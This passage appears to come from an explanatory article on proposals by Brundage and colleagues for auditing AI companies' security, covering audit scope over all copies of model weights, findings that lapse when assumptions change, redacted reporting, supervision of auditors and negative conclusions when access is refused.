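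The proposal handles incomplete scope better. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might examine a company's best-protected product and miss other versions of its models, including custom weights in a data center that a customer controls. They also warn that a company might defend its public service well but protect its stored weights less. At higher levels, the auditor would look for these other copies instead of accepting the boundary management drew.

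They also want audit findings to lapse when an important assumption stops being true. If Halden moved its weights to a new provider, a finding about the old provider would no longer be current. A SOC 2 report stays the same after such a move, and customers might not learn about the move until the next report.

Readers outside the company would get a summary or redacted report, while the board and sometimes regulators would see the full version. This is more than the public gets from a SOC 2 report, but outsiders would still have to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that an independent body supervise auditors and that, at AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company pay them.

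One proposal is that an auditor should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. If that rule applied to rented clouds, AI companies would have a reason to negotiate access for auditors before signing a lease. An auditor who could not examine Brandt would have to say so and report lower confidence in the finding, even if Halden had cooperated fully.
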